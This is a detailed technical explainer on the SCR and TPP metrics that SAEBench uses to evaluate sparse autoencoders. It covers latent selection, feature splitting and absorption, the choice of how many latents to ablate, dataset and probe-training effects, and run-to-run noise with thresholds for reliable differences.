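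Karvonen and colleagues say they use a signed ranking because they want only latents that actively contribute to the targeted class, but a positive score does not guarantee this. For example, a latent for teeth that fires on dentists and pushes the accountant probe towards "no" has a positive score for the accountant probe, for the same reason as the masculine-pronoun latent. Ablating it could damage the dentist probe more than the accountant probe, and TPP would then record poor isolation even if the latent represented dentistry perfectly. To avoid this, the evaluator would also have to require that a latent fire more on the targeted class than on the others, which the published formula does not do.

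#### A different description in the audit

The appendix of Chanin's audit describes another rule for SCR, in which the evaluation picks the latents whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without the cue. That rule ignores direction and would put charity work first in the table above.

The wording is probably imprecise. Chanin ran SAEBench's own evaluation on an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, and came very close to the published scores. With ten latents ablated, he got an SCR of 0.287, compared with the published 0.284. A rule that ignored direction would be unlikely to match so closely by chance. However, this comparison covers only real language models. Chanin built new tasks for his tests on synthetic data, and he describes the latents ablated there only as those "most associated with" the cue.

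### Choosing latents with a judge or with cue labels

The attribution score needs a probe, and for SCR there are two candidates. The 2024 paper tried both.

One method stays close to SHIFT and ranks latents by their attribution to the biased probe itself. Since that probe uses both gender and profession, the top of the list contains latents for both. In SHIFT, a person separated them, while Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, Claude received the five passages that activated it most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five output tokens that the latent most promoted. It then rated the latent's relation to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4.

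The other method ranks latents by their attribution to the separate gender probe. SAEBench uses only this method, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a judge.

#### How good the judge was

Karvonen and colleagues found that the judge often gave a 0 to latents that were related to a concept. They therefore counted any latent with a score of 1 or more as related, although their instructions define 1 to mean that no example is directly related to the concept and only single tokens are distantly related.

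The paper describes the filter in two ways, and a wrong rating has different consequences under each. In one passage, the filter selects latents that show some relation to a concept for ablation. In another, it selects latents unrelated to the intended label. If the concept is gender and the label is profession, a wrong 0 leaves a gender latent in place under the first rule but ablates a profession latent under the second. A latent with no clear meaning would be left in place under the first rule and ablated under the second.

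To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised its instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, above the 0.4 they considered reasonable. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these figures correspond to agreement on 72 and 79 percent of examples. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.44 from 60 examples has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true value could easily be below 0.4. The measured value is probably also too high, because the researchers tuned the instructions on hand-labelled examples and report no check on fresh ones.

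#### What the correlations show

The main evidence for dropping the judge is that scores before and after its filter correlate at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. If the filter hardly changes the scores, an evaluator can avoid the expense of running the judge.

A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance in one score unexplained by the other, and 0.88 leaves just under a quarter. The autoencoders in the comparison also differed widely in design and sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If half of them scored around 0.1 and half around 0.4 under both procedures, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each half, the correlation would be 0.90 even with no correlation within either half. The published figures therefore support using the unfiltered score to tell a poor design from a good one, but not to choose between two good ones.

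The judge also mattered in the case of an untrained autoencoder with random weights, which did relatively well on TPP for Gemma-2-2B without it. Karvonen and colleagues explain this by the autoencoder's L0 of about 9,000, far more than the 2,304 entries in the model's activation vector. With so many active latents, some of their directions will line up with any probe, whatever the latents respond to. The scores with and without the judge began to agree only once training had made the autoencoder sparser. Attribution alone does not test whether a latent is intelligible, so an evaluator who drops the judge has to compare only reasonably sparse autoencoders.

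The judge found most of the latents chosen by the cue probe interpretable, particularly in autoencoders with an L0 between 20 and 100, which supports the cheaper method of selecting latents with the probe. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) reports that human inspection also supported this finding.

#### Two probes with different weights

Choosing latents by cue labels has a drawback that the judge's method avoids. The latents are ranked using the gender probe, but the score depends on how ablating them affects the biased probe, which has different weights. Suppose a latent for women's first names has a dot product of 0.5 with the gender probe but only 0.05 with the biased probe, which learned to rely on pronouns instead. The latent takes one of the *N* places, yet ablating it barely changes the score. An autoencoder can therefore lose points even if it represents gender cleanly, because the *N*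 latents chosen are not the ones whose ablation would remove the most bias.

### The skyline objection

Marks and colleagues had already used cue labels to choose latents, in a comparison for SHIFT that they called the "feature skyline". Of the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, they ablated the 55 that contributed most to its accuracy on gender, measured on the balanced set. They expected this to show how well SHIFT could do if direct knowledge of the cue replaced human judgement. Karvonen and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2024 paper that their cue-probe method corresponds to this skyline.

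Unlike SHIFT, the cue-probe method requires advance knowledge of the cue and examples in which the cue and label disagree. A gender probe trained only on male professors and female nurses would be the same classifier as the biased profession probe, since the two labels agree on every biography. Training a separate gender probe requires biographies of female professors or male nurses. SCR therefore measures how well an autoencoder helps to remove a known cue, not whether anybody could have discovered the cue by looking at the latents.

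The judge's method is closer to discovery but also falls short, because its prompt lists "gender" among the concepts to be rated. A person using SHIFT had to notice that a latent concerned gender without being given such a list.

Despite these two points, a benchmark can legitimately use the cue labels. An evaluator has to know which texts are about women to test whether a small set of latents represents gender. Using labels also keeps the mistakes of a human or AI judge out of the comparison. The objection applies to citing a high SCR score as evidence that an autoencoder would work well in SHIFT.

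In the original experiment, human judgement did better than the "skyline" on one measure, even though the name suggests an upper limit. These are the accuracies, in percent, that Marks and colleagues reported in 2024. The last column gives the accuracy on profession for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst-group accuracy |
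|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT and the skyline have the same SCR score, (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 13 points. Both methods ablated 55 latents out of the same 67, so they shared at least 43, and each ablated at most 12 that the other did not. The choice of latents can therefore change worst-group accuracy substantially without changing SCR.

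### Concepts that spread over many latents

Ranking latents works best when a concept has a few latents of its own. Feature splitting and feature absorption prevent this in different ways.

#### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a general one, in a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. They trained a probe to detect tokens that start with the letter L, and two latents matched it, one for the capital and one for the lower case. They do not consider this a serious problem for interpretation, because both latents are easy to find and understand.

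Splitting becomes a problem for SCR when it produces more than *N* latents. A latent for women might split into latents for "she", "her", women's first names, titles and family roles. Each then accounts for part of the gap in the probe's output. An evaluator who ablates ten of them leaves the rest in place, even if every latent is clear to a human reader.

#### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific latent activates instead of a general one on certain inputs. This occurs when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so the latent for "short" can absorb the "starts with S" direction, and the general "starts with S" latent then stays off on that word.

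Chanin and colleagues traced this case in Gemma-2-2B. The main latent for "starts with S" fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's direction matched the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating this second latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so that component caused it. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

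Attribution scores are averages over many texts, so they are poor at finding latents that have absorbed a concept in rare cases. Suppose a general latent for women fires at strength 4 and has a dot product of 0.5 with the gender probe, so it contributes 2.0 to the probe's output. In 2 percent of women's biographies, a latent for "midwife" fires instead, at strength 5 and with a dot product of 0.4, also contributing 2.0. If neither latent fires on men, the attribution scores are 0.98 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.96 for the general latent and 0.02 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the "midwife" latent. The "midwife" latent's score is about fifty times lower, although it contributes just as much on the texts where it fires.

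Absorption can lower completeness when *N* is small and isolation when *N* is larger. With a small *N*, the evaluator ablates the general latent but not "midwife", so the midwives' biographies keep their gender information. A larger *N* may also ablate "midwife", but this removes legitimate evidence that the person is a nurse.

#### Feature hedging

Autoencoders with too few latents have a related fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when two concepts are correlated and there is room for only one, the latent for that concept also takes in part of the other. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two artificial features, the second of which occurred only with the first. The latent mostly followed the first feature, but it also matched the second about a quarter as closely. Mixing the two reduced the reconstruction error. In autoencoders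 for real language models, they detected this hedging at every size they tested, up to 65,536 latents.

Hedging could plausibly cause problems for SCR because gender and profession are correlated in ordinary text. A latent for nursing could include a small component of "female", and ablating more latents would not separate the two because they share one direction. Enlarging the dictionary tends to reduce hedging but worsen absorption, and shrinking it tends to do the reverse.

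### Why one *N* cannot suit every autoencoder

In a hypothetical example, three autoencoders represent gender in 1, 10 and 40 latents, and within each autoencoder every gender latent supplies an equal share of the cue. The biased probe is 20 points less accurate than the oracle, and removing any fraction of the cue closes the same fraction of that gap. If *N* exceeds the number of gender latents, the rest of the *N* are latents that are more weakly connected to gender but also help to predict profession. Ablating each of these lowers accuracy by 0.4 points.

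At *N* = 10, the autoencoder with one gender latent gains 20 points from removing it and loses 3.6 from nine unnecessary ablations. Its score is 16.4 / 20 = 0.82. With ten gender latents, the score is a perfect 1.00. With 40, the ablation removes a quarter of the cue and the score is 0.25. Other values of *N* give other rankings:

| Latents that hold gender | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
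| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Each autoencoder ranks first when *N* equals the number of its latents that represent gender. At *N* = 10, the autoencoders with the fewest and the most gender latents both score lower than the third. The ranking at *N* = 40 is the reverse of the ranking at *N* = 1. These differences do not reflect purity, since the gender latents in all three autoencoders represent only gender.

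The penalty on the concentrated autoencoder depends on how much harm unnecessary ablations do. If ablating the extra latents had no effect on the biased probe, the autoencoder would score 1.00 at every setting. That is unlikely for large *N*, because a larger *N* reaches further down the list of latents associated with gender, and in biographies many of these will also be related to a person's work.

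TPP should respond differently to a larger *N*. The added latents are the ones that contribute most to the targeted probe after those already ablated. Ablating them will often lower that probe's accuracy further, which raises the score unless the other probes' accuracy falls as much. A large *N* is therefore less risky for TPP than for SCR, and a small *N* is riskier for TPP.

SAEBench's headline results use a single *N*. An evaluator could instead report the whole curve of scores against *N*, or the smallest number of latents needed to close, say, half the gap to the oracle. Reporting the smallest number would directly reward an autoencoder that concentrates a concept in few latents.

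### How the scores change with *N*

Chanin evaluated two Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at seven values of *N*. These are the means of five runs:

| *N* | SCR, 65,000 latents | SCR, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.215 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
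| 20 | 0.263 | 0.363 | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.347 | 0.157 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.345 | 0.400 |

For the larger autoencoder, SCR doubles between 10 and 50 ablated latents and then levels off. The drop from 0.364 to 0.351 is smaller than the spread between runs. For the smaller autoencoder, SCR peaks at 50 and then falls by about a quarter, as would be expected if further ablations had stopped removing the cue and begun to remove evidence for the label. The smaller autoencoder scores clearly higher than the larger one at 10 latents, but no longer does by 100.

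Chanin also tested one autoencoder each for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. SCR was highest with 100 latents ablated for GPT-2 and 500 for Llama. Across the four autoencoders, the best *N* ranged from 50 to 500.

TPP rises with each increase in *N*. At *N* = 10, a score of 0.025 means the targeted probes lost only 2.5 percentage points more accuracy than the others. At *N* = 500, the difference is 34.5 points, close to the most a probe can lose before its accuracy falls to chance.

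TPP can be low at small *N* even if the autoencoder has not scattered each profession over hundreds of latents. A dentist's biography may mention teeth, surgery, a clinic and a dental degree, and each of these should have its own latent. Suppose these and other clues give the dentist probe a total of +3.0, and the ten best latents supply 0.25 each. Ablating all ten lowers the total to +0.5, and the probe still classifies the biography as a dentist's. Accuracy changes only when the remaining evidence is too weak for that classification, so TPP at small *N* may be close to zero even for an autoencoder with very clean latents. TPP at *N* = 10 can therefore penalize an autoencoder for using more than ten latents to represent a category as broad as a profession.

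#### Three headline settings

The papers that use these scores do not share a standard *N*. The 2024 paper ablates up to 50 latents in its main results for Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench's headline figure uses 20, and Chanin calls 10 canonical. For the Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing *N* alone raises SCR from 0.174 at 10 to 0.263 at 20 and 0.349 at 50, so scores from different papers are comparable only if *N* is the same.

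In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues justify ablating 20 latents on the grounds that a person could inspect that many by hand. They report that the differences between designs are consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, which they regard as too many for human analysis. The consistency from 5 to 50 is the best evidence that the exact number matters little, at least when comparing designs as different as ReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders.

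The reason for choosing 20 is less convincing. Nobody inspects the latents in an SCR evaluation, and when people inspected them in SHIFT, they read 67 and ablated 55. Inconvenience also doesn't explain the breakdown at 500. If a score measured only how well an autoencoder separates concepts, ablating more latents might shrink the differences between designs but should not change their ranking. The toy case suggests why the ranking can change. When *N* is large, autoencoders that spread a concept widely score better than those that keep it in a few latents. Chanin's synthetic tests are consistent with this for SCR, whose correlation with known quality turns from positive to negative as *N* grows. In his training runs, both scores fall as training proceeds when *N* is large.

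Karvonen and colleagues (2024) chose *N*, the number of latents to ablate, by raising it until the autoencoders' scores differed by a statistically significant amount. They found that larger language models needed a larger *N*, and they called the best choice an open problem because nobody knows how many latents a good autoencoder should use for a concept. Their rule ensures that autoencoders get different scores, but not that the one with the higher score is better. The scores would also differ significantly if *N* happened to suit how one design divides up concepts.

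## How datasets and probe training change the scores

Even with the number of ablated latents fixed, the same autoencoder can get quite different SCR and TPP scores on different texts. The scores also depend on the probes' training settings, which affect how much bias there is to remove.

### Two datasets and two spurious cues

SAEBench takes every SCR and TPP text from Bias in Bios or from a collection of Amazon product reviews. In the reviews, the intended label is the product category and the spurious cue is sentiment. Neuronpedia lists a reviews file whose name ends in "1and5", so SAEBench probably uses only one-star and five-star reviews, where sentiment is strongest. Karvonen and colleagues give these classes:

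| | Bias in Bios | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label | Profession | Product category |
| Spurious cue | Gender | Sentiment |
| Pairs for SCR | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher | Books / music (CDs and vinyl); electronics / software; office products / pet supplies; toys and games / industrial and scientific |
| Classes for TPP | Accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker | Toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, electronics |

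Both scores use 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens.

Four of the eight SCR pairs use gender as the cue, and the other four use sentiment. Because SCR tests the removal of only these two cues, a high average is weak evidence about other kinds of cue, such as a document's length or formatting. Five of TPP's ten classes also appear in an SCR pair, so agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation.

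TPP's result depends on how similar its classes are. Karvonen and colleagues meant it to use related classes, but the professions tested include dentists and filmmakers, who have little in common. For the Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia reports that ablating 100 latents lowers the targeted probes' accuracy by 24 points and the other probes' accuracy by 1 point. With 500 latents, the losses are 41 points and 2 points. The score is therefore nearly equal to the targeted probes' loss. The autoencoder may separate professions well, or these professions may be easy to separate. A group such as dentists, surgeons and nurses would be a harder test of how well the autoencoder isolates each profession.

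### The 0.6 rule

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues kept only pairs for which the biased probe was at least 60 percent accurate on both signals, such as gender and profession. A biased probe's two accuracies on a balanced set add up to about 150 percent, so if each is at least 60 percent, neither can exceed about 90 percent. The probe's predictions must therefore match each signal in roughly 20 to 80 percent of the texts where the two conflict.

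The upper limit keeps the denominator of SCR, the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the probe's, from vanishing. A probe with an accuracy of 0.55 on gender would score about 0.95 on profession. The oracle for professors and nurses in the original SHIFT experiment reached 0.93, so there would be no gap.

The case for the lower limit is weaker. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a probe is 95 percent accurate on one signal and 50 percent on the other, ablating the dominant signal cannot improve accuracy on the weak one by much. That is true if the probe has learned nothing about the weak signal, but a probe can be 50 percent accurate on a signal it has learned. Suppose gender adds or subtracts 3 from a probe's output and profession adds or subtracts 2. Gender always determines the prediction, so the probe is 50 percent accurate on profession. Removing gender completely would raise this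 to 100 percent, while removing a quarter of it would change nothing. In a test on Pythia-70M in the same paper, ablating latents of a single TopK autoencoder raised a probe's accuracy on profession from 59 percent, just below the limit, to 90 percent.

The rule excludes probes that barely use the cue and so need little debiasing, but it also excludes probes that rely mostly on the cue and need debiasing most. SCR therefore tests SAEs only on moderately biased probes. Weakly represented concepts are also left out. Karvonen and colleagues did not use the Amazon reviews with Pythia-70M because probes on that model were poor at identifying product categories.

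Whether a pair passes depends on the language model and the probe's training as well as the texts. The 2024 rule covered six pairs. SAEBench added surgeon/psychologist and attorney/teacher, but its paper does not say whether they meet the rule. The software's PyPI page, *SAE Bench*, says it mainly supports Pythia and Gemma models. Anyone who adapts it to another model should recheck the biased probes' accuracies before trusting the scores.

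### One autoencoder, two datasets

In Chanin's evaluations with ten latents ablated, the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope autoencoder scored 0.287 on all eight SCR pairs and, in a separate experiment, 0.208 on the four Bias in Bios pairs alone.

He does not give a separate score for the Amazon reviews, but one can be inferred if all eight pairs count equally. The full score is then the average of the two datasets' scores, so (0.208 + *x*) / 2 = 0.287 and *x* = 0.366. This estimate combines three runs on the biographies with five on the full set, and the spread between those runs makes it uncertain by roughly 0.03 either way. The difference between the datasets is much larger, at 0.16.

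On this estimate, ablating ten latents closes about a fifth of the gap to the oracle on biographies and more than a third on reviews. This may be because a few latents capture the sentiment of very positive and very negative reviews, while information about gender or profession is spread across more latents. The biased probes may also start at different distances from their oracles on the two datasets. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

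A difference this large can change a ranking. For example, another autoencoder that scored 0.26 on biographies and 0.28 on reviews would average 0.27 and rank below the Gemma Scope autoencoder, even though it does better on biographies. Someone interested in gender bias would learn more from the biography scores than from the combined one.

### How training sets the bias

Because gender and profession always agree in the biased training set, the details of training determine how far a probe relies on each. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is +2 or −2 for profession, another is +1 or −1 for gender, and the signs always match:

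- Plain gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its entry. The weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and profession contributes four times as much to the output as gender.
- Adam, the training algorithm that Karvonen and colleagues used in 2024, rescales the steps for each weight separately. The two weights stay equal, and profession contributes only twice as much.
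- An L1 penalty on the weights, which SAEBench applies, favours the entry that gives more output per unit of weight. After enough training, the probe ignores gender altogether.

All three probes are perfect on the training data, but an ablation of gender latents would affect them very differently.

Karvonen and colleagues saw similar effects on real models. With a large batch size (the number of texts used for each update of the weights), the probes for Gemma-2-2B were less than 55 percent accurate on gender. Smaller batches gave a more even mix of the two signals. This may be because smaller batches mean more updates. One pass through 4,000 texts takes 250 updates with a batch size of 16, but 16 updates with a batch size of 250. A high learning rate, which makes each update larger, made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary.

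They settled on a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001. A benchmark can reasonably choose settings that produce a measurable bias, but the amount of bias then depends partly on those settings. The settings also changed between the two papers. The 2024 paper trained its probes for 5 passes through the data and lists no L1 penalty, while SAEBench trains its probes for 20 passes with an L1 penalty of 0.001. The starting accuracies published in 2024, such as 0.64 on gender and 0.86 on profession for Gemma-2-2B, may therefore not apply to SAEBench's probes.

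The direction of the bias matters because the two directions can score very differently, especially when many latents are ablated. Neuronpedia gives these figures for the 16,000-latent autoencoder:

| Latents ablated | SCR, direction 1 | SCR, direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 500 | −0.02 | 0.33 |

SAEBench's headline score probably uses whichever direction leaves the biased probe more room to improve. If so, training the probes differently could switch the direction for some pairs, which would change the score even though the autoencoder was the same. The new score might not match the one in the other direction's column, because retraining the probes would also change the gap to the oracle.

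#### Batch size on synthetic data

Chanin tested the effect of batch size on synthetic data, where he could measure how closely an autoencoder's latents match the true features. He calculated the rank correlation between SCR and this measure of quality, which is 1 if both put the autoencoders in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. With ten latents ablated, the results for 39 autoencoders were:

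| Batch size | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.54 |

SAEBench's default batch size of 16 does best on both measures of quality. This is some support for the default, because Karvonen and colleagues chose it earlier, using real language models. With only 39 autoencoders, the differences between 8, 16 and 32 could be due to chance, but the drop at 64 is less likely to be.

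The sweep also used a single random draw of synthetic tasks. Over three draws, including this one, the average correlation at a batch size of 16 was 0.64, so the average for the other two must have been below 0.6. The choice of tasks therefore mattered about as much as quadrupling the batch size. Chanin writes that batch size and the L1 penalty also affect TPP, but his sweep covers only SCR.

### Perfect and partial correlations

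In ordinary data, a cue rarely predicts the label perfectly. Most nurses are women, but a typical collection of biographies includes some male nurses, and training on these examples pushes a probe to rely on profession more than gender.

Let *c* be the share of training texts in which cue and label agree, and *q* the share of conflicting texts in which the probe follows the label. If the probe gets all the agreeing texts right, its accuracy on the training data is

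$$A_{\mathrm{train}} = c + (1 - c)\,q$$

In SAEBench's biased set, *c* is 1, so training accuracy is 100 percent whatever *q* is. The best ablation of the Pythia-70M professor/nurse probe raises *q* from 0.45 to 0.89. If *c* were 0.9, that increase would raise training accuracy from 94.5 to 98.9 percent. Ordinary training on partly correlated data would therefore already push the probe in the direction that SCR rewards.

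A probe trained on such data would usually start closer to the oracle, so ablation could improve it less. Suppose an ablation removes the cue completely but also lowers accuracy by 3 points because it damages information about the label. The score is (20 − 3) / 20 = 0.85 if the cue had lowered accuracy by 20 points, but only (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 if the cue had lowered it by 4 points. An autoencoder that scores well on SCR could therefore bring little benefit to a mildly biased classifier.

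Perfect correlation between the cue and the label gives the benchmark a wide gap to measure. It also matches the situation SHIFT was designed for, in which no available example separates the two. The scores apply most directly to that situation.

### The broader design of sae-probes

A newer test in SAEBench, sae-probes, uses far more data. It comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. The test sets average 1,945 examples. For each task, the researchers picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those latents alone. They chose the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best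 on held-out data.

Despite this breadth, sae-probes takes only about 5 minutes per autoencoder after 25 minutes of setup, according to PyPI, while SCR takes 6 minutes after 22 minutes of setup. The standalone version, described in PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, saves a separate result for every dataset, so users can check whether a few datasets drive the average.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests he audited, and he points to the number of datasets and the cross-validation as its main design choices. His explanation is plausible, but a comparison with SCR and TPP can't confirm it, because sae-probes tests whether a few latents can detect a concept and involves no ablation. SAEBench's original sparse-probing test is a closer comparison. It has the same aim but uses only five datasets, and its scores vary more between runs.

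TPP could adopt both features fairly easily, because SAEBench's original sparse-probing test already includes texts labeled by European language, programming language and news topic. SCR is harder to extend because every text needs two labels and the dataset must contain all four combinations of them. TPP doesn't have this restriction, but SAEBench runs it on the same two datasets as SCR.

Cross-validation would not determine how biased SCR's probe should be. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in any held-out part of the biased set, so a probe that uses only gender and a probe that uses only profession would both score perfectly. Validating on balanced texts would favour the least biased probe, removing much of the bias that SCR is meant to measure.

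### Later work on the same two datasets

Newer studies still use the original datasets. *AbsTopK* (2025), which introduced an autoencoder whose latents can be positive or negative, measured SCR on Bias in Bios and Amazon Reviews. Gupte and colleagues used the same two datasets in November 2026. Neither study can show whether a ranking of autoencoders would hold for other cues, languages or kinds of data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest extending sparse probing to vision and biology models, but they report no SCR or TPP results for either.

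*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a limited check of whether a conclusion holds across pairs. It compares a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-70M with a variational version, which treats latent activations as random quantities during training. Only 1,474 of the variational version's 8,192 latents were still in use. Having fewer live latents can make selective ablation easier, so the study examined whether this could explain the scores. For the professor and nurse pair, the results indicated that it could for TPP but not for SCR.

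The SCR result was the same at seven of eight points covering further biography pairs and the Amazon reviews. The TPP result held on both datasets when the comparison used the TopK autoencoder's most active latents, but with a random subset of latents, the Amazon result was no better than chance. The Amazon results also call for caution because they come from Pythia-70M. Karvonen and colleagues had dropped the reviews for that model because its product-category probes were too weak.

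## Whether repeated evaluations agree

An SCR or TPP score can change between measurements even when the datasets, probe settings and *N* are fixed. Testing the same autoencoder again with another random seed gives a slightly different score, and this variation is called reseed noise. Retraining the autoencoder from different starting weights gives different latents, and so a different score. The score also changes between checkpoints, which are copies of the autoencoder saved during a single training run.

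Which kind of spread matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that one published autoencoder scores higher than another, reseed noise is the main concern. If the claim is that one design is better than another, it also has to hold when someone retrains both. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of single-seed benchmarks in Bayesian deep learning, separates the two with the law of total variance:

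$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{score} \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[\text{score} \mid \theta]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is one trained model. The first term is the average noise from evaluating the same model repeatedly, and the second is the variation between training runs. Repeating the evaluation a hundred times reduces only the first term's contribution.

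### Evaluating the same autoencoder again

Fixing the random seed is enough to meet Karvonen and colleagues' reproducibility requirement for SAEBench, but the resulting score still depends on one random draw.

To measure the noise, Chanin ran the evaluations with five seeds on each of his four public autoencoders: the two from Gemma Scope and those for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. He turned off the stored activations so that no run could reuse another's data. A new seed therefore probably changes the sample of texts as well as the training of the probes. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores as a percentage of their mean:

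| *N* | SCR, Gemma 65k | SCR, Gemma 16k | SCR, GPT-2 | SCR, Llama | TPP, Gemma 65k | TPP, Gemma 16k | TPP, GPT-2 | TPP, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 11 | 19 | 14 | 29 | 20 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 16 | 42 | 25 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 39 | 39 | 14 | 18 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 36 | 31 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 23 | 18 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
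| 100 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 14 | 11 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 12 | 27 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

On the 65k Gemma Scope autoencoder, SCR varies by 3 to 6 percent of its mean. TPP varies by 14 to 39 percent for *N* up to 100, but by 2.8 percent at *N* = 500. The sae-probes accuracy for the same autoencoder varies by about 0.2 percent.

TPP's standard deviation is 0.010 at both *N* = 10 and *N* = 500. As a percentage of the mean score, it is much lower at *N* = 500 because the mean rises from 0.025 to 0.345.

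Published scores show the same noise. For the 16k Gemma Scope autoencoder at *N* = 10, SAEBench's public results give a TPP of 0.025, while Chanin's five runs average 0.037. Chanin's average is almost 50% higher, but the difference is less than one standard deviation (0.015).

The two scores may be noisy for different reasons. Suppose that ablating 500 latents changes a fifth of the probe's answers on SCR's 1,000 test texts, and that the probe's accuracy was 20 points below the oracle's before ablation. Random selection of the test texts would then give the accuracy gain a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.2/1000}$, or 1.4 points. Dividing by the 20-point gap gives 0.07 on the SCR scale. Averaging over eight independent pairs reduces this to 0.025, close to the 0.022 that Chanin observed on the 65k autoencoder. Larger test sets might therefore remove much of SCR's noise.

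The same reasoning doesn't work for TPP at *N* = 10. If an ablation changes 3 percent of the answers, sampling the test texts should produce a standard deviation of only about 0.002 in the average over ten classes, a fifth of the observed value. A more likely cause is that retrained probes rank the latents differently. If an important latent drops out of the top ten for one profession and that profession's score falls by 0.10, the average over ten classes falls by 0.01.

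### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose an evaluator scores two autoencoders once each. If the runs are independent and each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is known, the scores of two equally good autoencoders would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, in only 5 percent of such comparisons.

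Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between $0.6s$ and $2.9s$. He therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

At *N* = 10, $s$ for SCR is 0.008 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.031. For TPP, $s$ is 0.010 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.039. That difference is larger than the autoencoder's mean TPP score of 0.025, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this autoencoder from one with a true TPP of zero.

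Averaging several runs helps. For $S$ runs of each autoencoder, Chanin gives the threshold as

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $s$ is now the pooled standard deviation of both sets of runs. He states that this comes to roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five. Those multipliers are too small. With three runs, the formula gives $2.776 \times \sqrt{2/3} = 2.27$, and with five it gives $2.306 \times \sqrt{2/5} = 1.46$. The quoted figures match the formula with the $\sqrt{2}$ left out, which would be right for comparing one average with a fixed number but not for comparing two averages. The corrected multipliers give these thresholds, with the 65k autoencoder's noise as the estimate of $s$:

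| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SCR, *N* = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
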